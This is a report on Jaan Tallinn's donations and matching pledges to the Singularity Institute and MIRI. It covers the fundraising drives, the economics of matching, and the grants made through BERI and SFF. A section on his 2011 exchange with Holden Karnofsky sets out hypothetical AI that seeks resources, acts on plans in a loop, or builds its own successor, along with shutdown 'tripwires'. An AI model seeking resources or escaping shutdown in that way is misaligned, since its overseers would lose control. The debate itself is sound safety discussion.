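# Jaan Tallinn's donations and matching pledges to the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2009 to 2026

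## Tallinn, the Singularity Institute and the first gifts

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the internet calling service Skype. He was an early large donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that very capable artificial intelligence could pose to humanity. The charity was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until January 2013. Tallinn's money reached it by several routes over the years, and there is almost no public record of the earliest gifts.

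### The donor and the institute

Tallinn was born in Soviet Estonia in 1972 and earned a degree in theoretical physics at the University of Tartu. He ran a video-game company before turning to peer-to-peer software, which lets users' computers exchange data directly instead of through a central server. That work led to Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then to Skype. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a founding engineer of both. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Both deal with existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival.

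Tallinn's money came first from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.5 billion. He then put much of his effort into other technology companies. By the spring of 2023 he had invested in nearly 180 start-ups, including the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the host's introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Pausing the AI Revolution*. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, cited a $900 million estimate of Tallinn's net worth in 2019 and reported that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. Tallinn, posting on the forum LessWrong as Jaan (2025), wrote that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, across all recipients.

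The institute was far smaller in 2009 and 2010. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who wanted to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a machine smarter than people whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote its own code. The institute also had a handful of other staff, a programme of visiting fellows and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In notes of an interview with the staff, Karnofsky (2011) recorded salaries between $36,000 and $80,000 and total spending of around $500,000 a year. The institute's chief operating officer, Amy Willey, put its gross receipts for 2009 at $631,794, so a gift of $63,000 would have been about a tenth of that year's income. The investor Peter Thiel had given about $250,000 of a recent year's income.

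MIRI has put its new name into posts on its website that it published before 2013. *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising post from December 2010, now gives the recipient of donations as the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the charity did not adopt for another two years. The name has also been changed in a quotation from Tallinn, who now appears to praise "MIRI's work". The copy of the announcement on LessWrong has "SIAI" in the quotation and keeps the old name throughout.

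### How the money travelled

The simplest route is a direct gift, where Tallinn sends the institute money and nobody else has to do anything. Direct gifts are also the easiest for an outsider to miss, because they become public only if the donor or the charity mentions them.

A matching pledge is a promise to give a set sum for each dollar that other people give, up to a limit called the cap. For example, a donor who promises to match gifts dollar for dollar, with a cap of $100,000, owes $60,000 if others give $60,000, but only $100,000 if they give $150,000. The figure in a fundraiser's headline is therefore a maximum, and working out what the donor paid also requires knowing how much others gave. A match is counterfactual if the charity would not have received the donor's money without the other gifts.

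Tallinn later gave mostly through intermediaries. He gave to, or acted on the advice of, separate organisations that chose or processed the grants. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he described working with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that would help to "institutionalize" him as he scaled up his giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended grants to him and other funders since 2019. A donor-advised fund is another kind of intermediary. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to a sponsoring charity, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should get the money. The sponsor makes the payment, so the recipient's books may show the sponsor's name instead of the donor's.

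Some grants to MIRI were meant for housed projects rather than MIRI's own research. A housed project is a separate undertaking that uses MIRI as its legal host, so funders pay MIRI and the project spends the money. The main example here is AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop.

### The first contact and the first gift

Tallinn told the 2018 audience that he found the argument that persuaded him on the blog Overcoming Bias, when Yudkowsky was writing there. Yudkowsky moved his writing to LessWrong early in 2009, and the meeting followed at about that time. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, recorded soon after the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models, Tallinn said the meeting took place "almost exactly 14 years ago", which puts it in the spring of 2009. He said he had tried to find holes in Yudkowsky's arguments and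 failed, then asked himself how he could help and "sent them some money".

That remark is the closest thing to a public record of the first gift, but it dates the meeting, not the payment. Other recollections are less precise. The interviewer in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019) credited Tallinn with ten years of meeting key figures and funding projects. This also suggests a start in 2009, but that round number could easily be off by a year.

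Sources from nearer the time suggest that Tallinn first gave in 2010. In its December 2010 announcement, the institute thanked Edwin Evans, whom it called a long-time donor, and Tallinn, "a more recent donor and supporter". The Lifeboat Foundation (2012), a non-profit concerned with existential risks, gave Tallinn an award and listed him among the institute's top ten donors since 2010. Neither statement excludes a gift in 2009. The institute could have called Tallinn a more recent donor than Evans even if he had first given eighteen months earlier, and a small first gift might not have put him in the top ten. Willey also told Karnofsky that receipts for 2010 would exceed those for 2009 because of large donations, but she did not name the donors.

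The 2009 meeting is fairly well established by Tallinn's own account. His first gift came between then and December 2010, plausibly in 2009, though that is unproven. Neither Tallinn nor the institute has published the amount.

Two details in the secondary accounts are hard to reconcile with this story. Kahn wrote that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind first awakened his concern about AI. Tallinn says he was already worried and invested in AI companies to have a voice in them. DeepMind was not founded until 2010, the year after he met Yudkowsky. The Lifeboat Foundation also counted him as an adviser and one of its top ten donors from 2007. If that is right, he was supporting work on existential risk two years before he met Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky changed which risk he put first.

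### Tallinn's reasons

Tallinn's statement for the December 2010 fundraiser is the earliest explanation of his support in his own words. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, that machines will take over that position this century and steer history from then on, and that humanity gets one attempt at the transition. He also supported the institute because he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, which made it "worth following them across 10 time zones". He gave much the same account in 2025, saying that when he became interested, almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at Oxford.

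In 2018 Tallinn said that the argument that had convinced him was recursive self-improvement, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. The argument is that a machine good enough at designing machines can improve its own design, the improved version can do so again and better, and the process may get beyond anyone's control before anyone reacts. Tallinn said he looks for flaws in such arguments as a programmer looks for bugs in code, and gives an argument some credence when he cannot find any.

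He described his giving in similar terms, saying he would offer promising people seed money, and more if they stayed and became productive. This pattern would fit a small gift in 2009 and a place among the top donors a year later, although he was speaking of ten to twenty organisations, not this one in particular.

Huw Price, the philosopher who founded CSER with Tallinn, recalled on the CSER website that during a taxi ride in Copenhagen, Tallinn rated his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn said in 2023 that his money mattered less than his repeating the arguments about AI risk to people who would listen to someone from Skype but not to the people who had first made them.

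### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was studying the same institute in the same years and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Singularity Summit*, a GiveWell blog post from June 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He explained in the comments that the institute's success seemed very unlikely, but that he had no further sense of its probability. He thought giving on that basis would mean falling for a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts money by describing a payoff so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for.

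Tallinn put the probability of death in an AI disaster in double digits, so he was not relying on minute chances. But Karnofsky doubted whether this particular group could do anything to prevent such a disaster. Tallinn's estimate, even if correct, doesn't show what a dollar given to the institute achieves.

Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed this with each other after the institute's staff named Tallinn as one of their two most impressive supporters and Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. They spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and continued by email until late June. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains Tallinn's most detailed defence of the institute from this period.

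Karnofsky's main objection was that later events would make the institute's work irrelevant. He thought people working with specialised AI programs would most likely overtake it well before anyone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match or exceed people in all areas. If an AGI came suddenly, he expected it to resemble Google Maps. It would take a user's goal, predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, score the outcomes, and display the best plan. It would not carry out the plan, just as Google Maps does not drive the car. Karnofsky agreed that a greedy or malicious owner could do terrible things with such a program, but thought that owner would have no use for research on friendliness.

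Tallinn answered on several fronts:

- A short additional program could turn the adviser into an actor, by asking it again and again for the best next step and executing the reply. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably easy.
- The safety of the design depended on the prediction step, which Karnofsky treated as an ordinary calculation. Tallinn thought that it was a rug with all the hard problems swept under it, since a system powerful enough to predict the world might seek resources or produce side effects in the course of predicting.
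- Developers always want more programming talent, so they would be tempted to set an early AGI to work on its own successor.

Near the end, Tallinn restated the objection as a chain of conditions. The first AGI must be of the Google Maps kind, *and* free of side effects, *and* never used to build an AGI of another kind, and Karnofsky must be at least 99 percent confident that all three hold. If the three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7 percent. Tallinn put the probability of the chain at less than 10 percent based on the number of "ands" alone, and probably under 1 percent after further evidence. He granted that the institute's work would have very little value for someone who did believe the chain.

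This answers half of the objection well. Karnofsky said that the summary was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough, and repeated that specialised AI would most likely overtake the institute first. Tallinn replied, less convincingly, that one cannot simply assume such a team of people and programs, any more than one can assume an asteroid strike that afternoon. Karnofsky responded with examples, such as a program that could do only philosophy, but better than any human. They left the disagreement as a difference of intuition.

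Later developments fit Tallinn's first point better than they fit either man's general picture. In a 2023 podcast interview with Tallinn, the host mentioned AutoGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop so that it pursued goals step by step, which is close to the addition Tallinn had described. But Karnofsky had expected people to write an algorithm that they understood, and Tallinn had thought a self-rewriting program more likely. In the same interview, Tallinn said that developers instead train a huge, opaque model on data and then examine the result.

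In the same exchange, Tallinn said that he knew little of the institute's research output and that its greatest contribution by far was pointing out the problem. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched for the staff's intelligence. He wanted them to build practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving system. He said they seemed to have enough funding for what they were doing, though more might let them widen the search for answers. The staff had told Karnofsky in February that they had no immediate plans for more money. On this evidence, Tallinn's early support gave the institute security and room to grow rather than rescuing work that was about to stop.

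The exchange did not persuade Karnofsky. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a LessWrong post, Karnofsky (2012) restated the Google Maps argument as a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He added that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would more than likely end in catastrophe, because nobody could test the theory first. He also doubted the organisation, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He complained that it lacked impressive endorsements and said he had not seen Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil endorse its specific views. That discussion did not mention Tallinn, who had publicly endorsed them. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing.

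Karnofsky conceded that the institute should perhaps have some funding, but less than it had. He suggested that donors who wanted to reduce existential risk use a donor-advised fund, with that purpose in its name, to hold their money until a better recipient appeared. He thought the institute would gain more from the incentive to improve than from the donations.

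## Matching pledges in the fundraisers of 2010 to 2014

Between December 2010 and August 2014, Tallinn put up matching money for four of the charity's fundraisers, each time with other donors. The four matching pools totaled $675,000. Tallinn paid only part of that, and the charity did not announce how the donors divided any of the pools.

The charity typically ran two large fundraisers a year, one in summer and one around the new year. Most included an offer to match gifts dollar for dollar up to a cap. The table shows who funded the match in each fundraiser up to the summer of 2014.

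| Drive | Matching pool | Who funded the match |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | Tallinn, Edwin Evans |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | 19 backers, including Evans, Rick Schwall and Luke Nosek |
| Winter 2011–12 | No match announced | – |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev, Brandon Reinhart |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | Evans, Andreev and six others |
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Schwall, Andreev |
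| Winter 2013–14 | $250,000 | Peter Thiel |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | Tallinn, Evans, Schwall |

### The four drives that Tallinn backed

Edwin Evans, Tallinn's partner in the first drive, ran a mobile-app start-up called Quinly. MIRI announced that the two men would match every gift made by 20 January 2011. Other donors gave the full $125,000, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* put the total at $250,000, to be spent on operations in 2011. That was about half of the institute's annual spending, which may be why its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more money.

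Tallinn did not take part in the next two drives but returned in July 2012, when MIRI (2012) listed him first among four matching donors. Donors to this drive could earmark their gifts for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills and was still part of the institute. The institute did not specify whether gifts earmarked for CFAR would be matched with money for CFAR, so some of Tallinn's money may have gone to rationality training instead of work on AI.

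That drive started slowly. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), a reminder on LessWrong, put the running total at $70,000. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that the other $80,000 came in by about 6 p.m. on 29 July, two days before the deadline.

The summer 2013 drive was the first of the four after the institute became MIRI. By then it had sold the Singularity Summit, and MIRI (2013) asked for money for research workshops and papers. At 8:45 p.m. on the last day, 15 August, the staff posted on Facebook that they were $555 short of the cap, and eight minutes later a donor named Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) called the drive the largest fundraiser in the organisation's history, at $400,000 including the match.

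In the summer of 2014, 116 donors reached the same cap of $200,000. MIRI (2014) counted employers' matching gifts and six months of any pledged monthly donation towards the total, so some of the matched donations had not yet been paid when the drive closed. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported more than $400,000 in all.

### The drives that other people matched

The institute went on using Tallinn's name in its appeals even when he funded no match, which makes it easy to credit him with too many. In December 2011, Louie (2011) posted the winter appeal on LessWrong with a shortened version of Tallinn's statement from the year before as an endorsement. That drive asked for $100,000, and MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) offered no match.

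Tallinn is not on the donor lists for two other drives. MIRI thanked 19 backers by name in *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) and eight in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012).

Thiel's matches were separate too. He funded the match in the winter of 2013–14, and he had backed a $400,000 challenge for the institute as early as May 2007 (Boing Boing, *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, 2007), two years before Tallinn met Yudkowsky.

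### Tallinn's share of the pools

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) comes closest to a published split. In it, Muehlhauser, still the executive director, listed the charity's approximate income by donor from March 2013 through February 2014. Tallinn gave $100,000, about 6 percent of the roughly $1.66 million listed. Thiel gave $250,000, which equals the cap on his winter match. The biggest gift was $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP from the programmer Jed McCaleb.

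Only one of Tallinn's four matching drives fell in those twelve months. If he paid his share promptly, it was at most $100,000 of the $200,000 pool, since the $100,000 may include a direct gift. Merritt, Schwall and Andreev supplied the rest of the pool.

That brings the most he could have paid across the four drives down from $675,000 to $575,000, and he must have paid less than that because his partners paid something each time. If the donors had split every pool equally, his share would have been about $217,000, but there is no evidence that they did, so this figure gives only a sense of scale. His actual share can't be determined from MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, because its totals include "matching funds leveraged".

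### What a matched gift adds

A donor who reads that a gift "will be matched dollar-for-dollar" naturally concludes that giving $1,000 brings the charity $2,000. That is true only under two conditions, which a short formula makes explicit. A gift of $1 under a one-to-one match brings the charity

1 + *a* × *b* dollars,

where *a* is the chance that the gift draws out matching money that other people's gifts would not have drawn out, and *b* is the chance that this matching money would otherwise never have reached the charity.

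Here is what that means for a gift of $1,000, with values chosen purely for illustration:

- If *a* and *b* are both 1, the charity gains $2,000, as advertised.
- If *a* is 1 but *b* is only 0.2, because the matching donor would probably have given the money anyway, the charity can expect $1,200.
- If other donors are going to reach the cap regardless, *a* is 0 and the charity gains $1,000, however sincere the matching donor is.

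All four of Tallinn's drives reached their caps, which suggests *a* was usually low. The 2012 drive reached its cap two days early, so other donors could probably have replaced any one small gift. The 2013 drive looks like the best case for a high *a*, since the gap at 8:45 that evening would have been nearly three times as large if another $1,000 had been missing. But Hoffman gave the exact sum needed, which suggests he was filling the gap and might have filled a somewhat larger one.

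Something similar may have happened in 2014. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the appeal from MIRI (2014) noticed that the progress bar had gone from 99 donors and about $80,000 to 104 donors and about $190,000, so five people had given about $110,000 between them. If a large donor would top up the total to the cap, a small gift made earlier partly replaces the large donor's money. The formula then overstates the small gift's effect, because it assumes that nobody else changes what they give.

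The formula also leaves out a benefit of small gifts. To remain a public charity, an American non-profit must show that normally a third of its support, and never less than a tenth, comes from the public. Gifts from a single donor count towards that share only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over several years. For a charity raising $500,000 a year, 2 percent of four years' income is $40,000, and anything Tallinn gave beyond that would have made the ratio worse. During the summer 2011 drive, readers shared a notice that the institute was running short of public support. Small gifts made it easier for the institute to accept Tallinn's money, whether or not he would have given it without them.

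### GiveWell's objection and the replies

The value of *b* depends on what the matching donor would have done otherwise, which outsiders rarely know. Karnofsky discussed this problem in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* in December 2011, between Tallinn's first and second matching drives. He wrote that GiveWell knew donors who were planning six-figure gifts to its top charities and would almost certainly agree to call them matches. GiveWell had decided not to ask them because they were going to give anyway, so it would be dishonest to tell small donors that they could double their money. He called presenting such gifts as matches "illusory matching" and guessed that it was the norm.

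Karnofsky allowed that some matches are real. A funder may agree to cover part of the cost of a specific project if others cover the rest, which he called coordination matching. In what he called influence matching, a funder truly refuses to give unless others do, in order to steer their money to a favoured charity. He disliked influence matching, even though it doubles the gift in the short run, because it rewards funders for attaching conditions to money they might have given freely. He advised donors to pick the best charity and ignore the match.

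Tallinn's pledges do not look like coordination matching, because they applied from the first dollar and the money went to the institute's general work rather than a project that needed a fixed sum. That leaves illusory matching, influence matching, or a mix of the two.

Several readers disagreed with Karnofsky in the comments. Vipul Naik argued that a matching donor spends exactly one dollar for each dollar of other people's giving that the match influences, and that small donors benefit from the big donor's vetting. Another reader, who regularly set up matches for charities, said that a successful match always led to a larger gift than originally planned. That would put *b* between 0 and 1, which is probably the common case. Karnofsky told Naik that vetting was a separate matter. This seems right, since a large unconditional gift would show the same confidence in the charity.

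Guy Srinivasan, one of the institute's matching donors, joined the discussion. During the summer 2011 drive, a sceptic on LessWrong had asked what the backers would do with their money if nobody matched it, and whether they had all agreed to spend it on a giant party. Srinivasan, who had pledged $1,100, about 1 percent of the pool, took up the idea. He said that if the drive reached only 80 percent of its goal, he would donate 80 percent of his pledge and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. The plan was non-binding, but it would make *b* equal to 1 for his share. Karnofsky thought it sounded like extortion. Srinivasan shared this worry and compared such a pledge to threatening a kitten to make the world pay.

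People who give on the basis of evidence continued the argument for years. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested respecting a match only if the funder would match gifts to any charity, since a funder who favours one charity will probably support it anyway. The programmer Jeff Kaufman was more forgiving in *Participating in Donation Matching*. He thought that most people hear a match as an invitation to join in, and that this is fine as long as the organisers answer honestly when asked where the money would otherwise go.

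GiveWell itself later ran matches. In 2020 a GiveWell staff member explained that it judged whether a matching donor would have given the money anyway by looking at the donor's giving history and talking to the donor. Kaufman objected in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that donors did not realise how much weaker this vetting was than GiveWell's vetting of charities.

Tallinn's pledges do badly on both tests. He offered to match gifts to one organisation, which he already funded and publicly supported when he first made the offer. He made no known promise like Srinivasan's about these four drives, though his 2025 matching pledge to MIRI had clearer terms.

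In the 2014 appeal that announced the match from Tallinn, Evans and Schwall, MIRI reported winning more than $60,000 in matching money and prizes through another event, Silicon Valley Gives, "from sources that wouldn't have otherwise given to MIRI". It did not make that claim about Tallinn and his partners, which also suggests a low value of *b*. A low value seems most likely for Tallinn, although he may well have given somewhat less if a drive had failed.

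### Whether the match drew in more gifts

A match can help a charity even when *b* is zero, if it persuades other people to give. The best-known test is a field experiment that the economists Dean Karlan and John List described in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). For the experiment, a liberal non-profit in the United States wrote to about 50,000 of its past donors. A third received an ordinary appeal. The others received the same letter with an offer to match each dollar they gave with one, two or three dollars.

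The offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent and the money given per letter by 19 percent, excluding the match itself. The more generous ratios did no better than one-to-one. These results give a charity good reason to use a big donor's money for a match and announce it, but little reason to offer more than one-to-one.

If matching had worked as well in Tallinn's four drives as in the political group's mailing, the match would have brought in about $108,000 of the $675,000 that other donors gave, or 16 cents for each dollar in the pools. This is a rough guess, because people who answer such a mailing may respond quite differently from readers of LessWrong, some of whom were openly suspicious of matching.

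The reasons MIRI's donors gave for donating suggest that matching had a smaller effect. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 why they had done so, and about 35 replied. Almost all of them cited the importance of the mission, and about half also mentioned the new focus on technical research. He did not mention matching in his summary. Twenty-one of the respondents had first come across the organisation through Yudkowsky's blog posts.

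The smaller donors who announced their gifts under the 2014 appeal on LessWrong did not mention the match either. One gave more than usual because of the list of recent accomplishments, and another, a student, wanted to start a habit of giving. A deadline with a progress bar may still have influenced some donors without their realizing it.

### The 2015 drive without a match

MIRI dropped the match in the summer of 2015. Its new executive director, Soares (2015), explained that the large donors who would normally have matched donations were giving to the fundraiser directly. He replaced the single cap with five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what MIRI would do with the money at each level. At the lowest target, it could continue all its current work and hire one to three more researchers.

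Soares's remark is the clearest evidence about *b* for the usual matching donors as a group, because they gave even when MIRI stopped asking them to match. He did not name them, so the remark does not establish that Tallinn gave in 2015, or how much.

The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than twice as many as in 2014. MIRI could evidently run a successful fundraiser without a match, but 2015 was an unusually good year for one. In January, a conference in Puerto Rico had brought leading AI researchers together with the small groups that worried about long-term risk, and Elon Musk had since given $10 million for AI safety research grants.

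## Grants through BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 on, most of Tallinn's traceable money for MIRI came through organisations that other people ran. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) made grants from money he had donated to it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, most of which he then pays himself. SFF publishes the amount of each grant, so these sums are easier to trace than his early gifts. But because other people helped set the amounts, they are a less clear indication of his own opinion of MIRI.

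### BERI's grants to MIRI

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI as a research fellow, co-founded BERI in early 2017. On 25 September 2017, BERI announced its first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI gave MIRI another $100,000 in December, during MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser. In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced a third grant from BERI of $600,000, which brought the total to $800,000.

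Tallinn probably funded BERI's first grant to MIRI, though not from the roughly $5 million he gave BERI's grants programme in December 2017, which came three months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says his donations funded BERI's grants to organisations, but it gives no dates. The largest sum on the timeline before December 2017 is $403,890 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that Karnofsky led by then, and that money was for BERI's staff and its work with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

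A grant may also be missing. The timeline stops in April 2018, a year before the $600,000 grant, and MIRI wrote in 2019 that BERI was already among its largest funders of the past few years. Two grants of $100,000 seem too small to fit that description, since MIRI was spending more than $5 million a year.

On the same day in 2019, MIRI announced $2,112,500 over two years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's support for that year came to about $2.31 million, nearly four times the grant from BERI, Tallinn's intermediary. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had once advised donors to hold their money until something better than the institute appeared.

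BERI then stopped handling Tallinn's grants to organisations. In a notice about the change, BERI said that Critch had been instrumental in the grants it had made with Tallinn's money, and that it expected him to keep advising Tallinn independently. In 2019 BERI's grants programme gave about $2 million to start SFF, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support.

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors use the results to decide where to give. It also has its own donor-advised fund, so its grant list attributes some early grants to that fund and others to Tallinn.

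### How the S-process sets a grant

SFF's method is the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) and the announcements for later rounds describe roughly this sequence:

1. Organisations apply for money.
2. A small group of assessors, whom SFF calls Recommenders, study the applications. For each applicant, every assessor draws up a marginal value function, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The assessors discuss their estimates and revise them.
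3. Each funder draws up similar functions for the assessors, stating how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. A spreadsheet simulates many ways of delegating the funders' money to the assessors, and turns all these estimates into amounts.
5. The funders adjust the amounts and settle what they intend to give.

A simplified example shows how the estimates are used to divide money. Suppose an assessor has $400,000 to split between two charities. The assessor estimates that the first dollar to charity A does 10 units of good, and that the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $500,000. For charity B, the value starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The first $200,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar does more good than B's first. After that, the next dollar does equal good at either charity, so they split the remaining $200,000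 equally. A ends up with $300,000 and B with $100,000.

If the funder gives this assessor control of only half the money, and gives the other half to a colleague who thinks A is worthless, the first assessor puts their whole $200,000 into A. Averaging the grants each assessor would have made with the full budget would instead give A $150,000.

SFF intends this result. It explains in its announcements that the process favours applications that at least one assessor is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, set the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI by averaging a committee's votes. An organisation that divides opinion as sharply as MIRI does should do better under the S-process.

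The assessors change regularly, and although Tallinn's published priorities guide them, they may support work outside those priorities. But Tallinn decides how far to trust each assessor, and he can change the amounts at the end or fund something that the process did not endorse. A grant to MIRI therefore shows that at least one assessor he trusted with money rated MIRI highly, and that he let the amount stand. This is weaker evidence of his own view than the $100,000 that MIRI listed under his name for 2013, when there was no such panel.

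Outsiders can't tell whose estimate led to a particular grant. Tallinn made his largest ordinary SFF grant to MIRI in the second round of 2020. Six people assessed that round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) names only Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, the two who agreed to be identified.

The lack of a grant is harder still to interpret, because the organisation may not have applied or the assessors may have preferred other applicants. In the 2019 and 2020 rounds, any one assessor could also veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The funder could still pay it, but it would not appear among the round's recommendations.

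### SFF's grants to MIRI itself

Up to November 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed four awards to MIRI's own work with Tallinn as the funder:

| Round | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $280,000 | Ordinary grant |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | Ordinary grant |
| 2024 | $54,000 | Ordinary grant |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 | Matching pledge |

In the first round of 2020, MIRI also received $40,000 from Jed McCaleb, the programmer who had given it cryptocurrency in 2013, and $20,000 from SFF's own fund. That fund began with Tallinn's money, but by the end of the round it had granted about $2.45 million, more than the roughly $2 million BERI had put in. Some of the money must have come from elsewhere, so the $20,000 may not have been Tallinn's.

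MIRI was Tallinn's largest grantee in that round, with about 30 percent of the $920,000 he gave, but it received only 3 percent of what SFF's own fund gave. Tallinn may have put more weight on an assessor who favoured MIRI, or the funders may have found it convenient to divide the payments that way. In the second round MIRI received his second-largest grant, after the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that BERI worked with. His two grants to MIRI totalled $823,000, about 11 percent of the $7.7 million it spent in 2020.

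There were then no grants for MIRI itself in 2021, 2022 or 2023, although Tallinn continued to fund AI Impacts through it. The 2024 grant was far smaller than the earlier ones. Only 12 of the 80 grants in that year's main round were smaller, and Tallinn was the only funder, so no other funder's preferences affected the amount.

SFF, Tallinn and MIRI are not known to have publicly explained the gap or the small sum. SFF publishes grant amounts but not the assessors' reasons. MIRI was well funded for at least part of the period. It has said that generous support in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go without fundraisers for the next few years, and at the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) reported having just over two years of reserves and no urgent need for more. It had also moved from technical research to public communication and policy. Any of this might have influenced an assessor, but nobody involved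 has connected it to the grants.

SFF's combined list also omits at least 15 grants from Tallinn, which appeared in its announcement for the last quarter of 2019. None was to MIRI itself, but the omission means that a year with no grants listed is not proof that he gave nothing.

MIRI itself is again absent from the 2026 list as it stood in November, even though SFF expected that year's main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range. The list does include money for two projects housed at MIRI, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program.

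### The terms of the 2025 pledge

The 2025 award was by far the largest of the four, and all of it depended on other people's donations. It was the largest matching pledge in that year's round and the only one not accompanied by an ordinary grant. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put the whole round at $34.33 million, so MIRI's pledge was nearly 5 percent of the total.

Tallinn had explained the idea that spring in a comment on his annual giving report, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). He called matching pledges an experiment to get applicants to "fundraise more widely", because SFF's money had become "ridiculously contested". He added that applicants could ignore the option.

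The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the algorithm favours applicants who ask for a match. It first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching and uses the assessors' estimates to value that money. It then adds the expected value of the outside donations it attributes to the match, and divides the total by the original value to get a multiplier. For example, if a grant is worth 100 units and the outside money adds another 30, the multiplier is 1.3. The algorithm multiplies every assessor's estimates for that applicant by this factor and allocates the money again.

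The applicant chooses most of the terms, including the matching rate, the deadline, the outside donations it hopes to raise and the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before matching starts. MIRI's award included no ordinary grant, which suggests that MIRI set that last amount at zero. MIRI therefore probably chose to make Tallinn's money conditional, in return for a better chance in the round.

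To be matched, a donation must arrive between the announcement of the pledge and the deadline, and it cannot come from Tallinn or from organisations he funds. It still counts if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never heard of the match. SFF argues that a $100,000 pledge which attracts another $100,000 does more good than a plain grant of the same size. That is right if the pledge attracts the money, but under these rules Tallinn would also match donations that would have come anyway.

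SFF pays even if the fundraising only partly succeeds, as long as the matching money for a quarter is at least $10,000. The pledge is not legally binding, and the funder must approve the final payment.

### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years on 1 December 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve and to need about $8 million a year after that. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set a goal of $6 million. Donors would have to give $4.4 million of that, and the pledge would supply the other $1.6 million by matching their first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, if the gifts came in by 31 December. MIRI told donors plainly that it would receive the grant only to the extent that they matched it, which it had not made plain in the four drives that Tallinn backed between 2010 and 2014.

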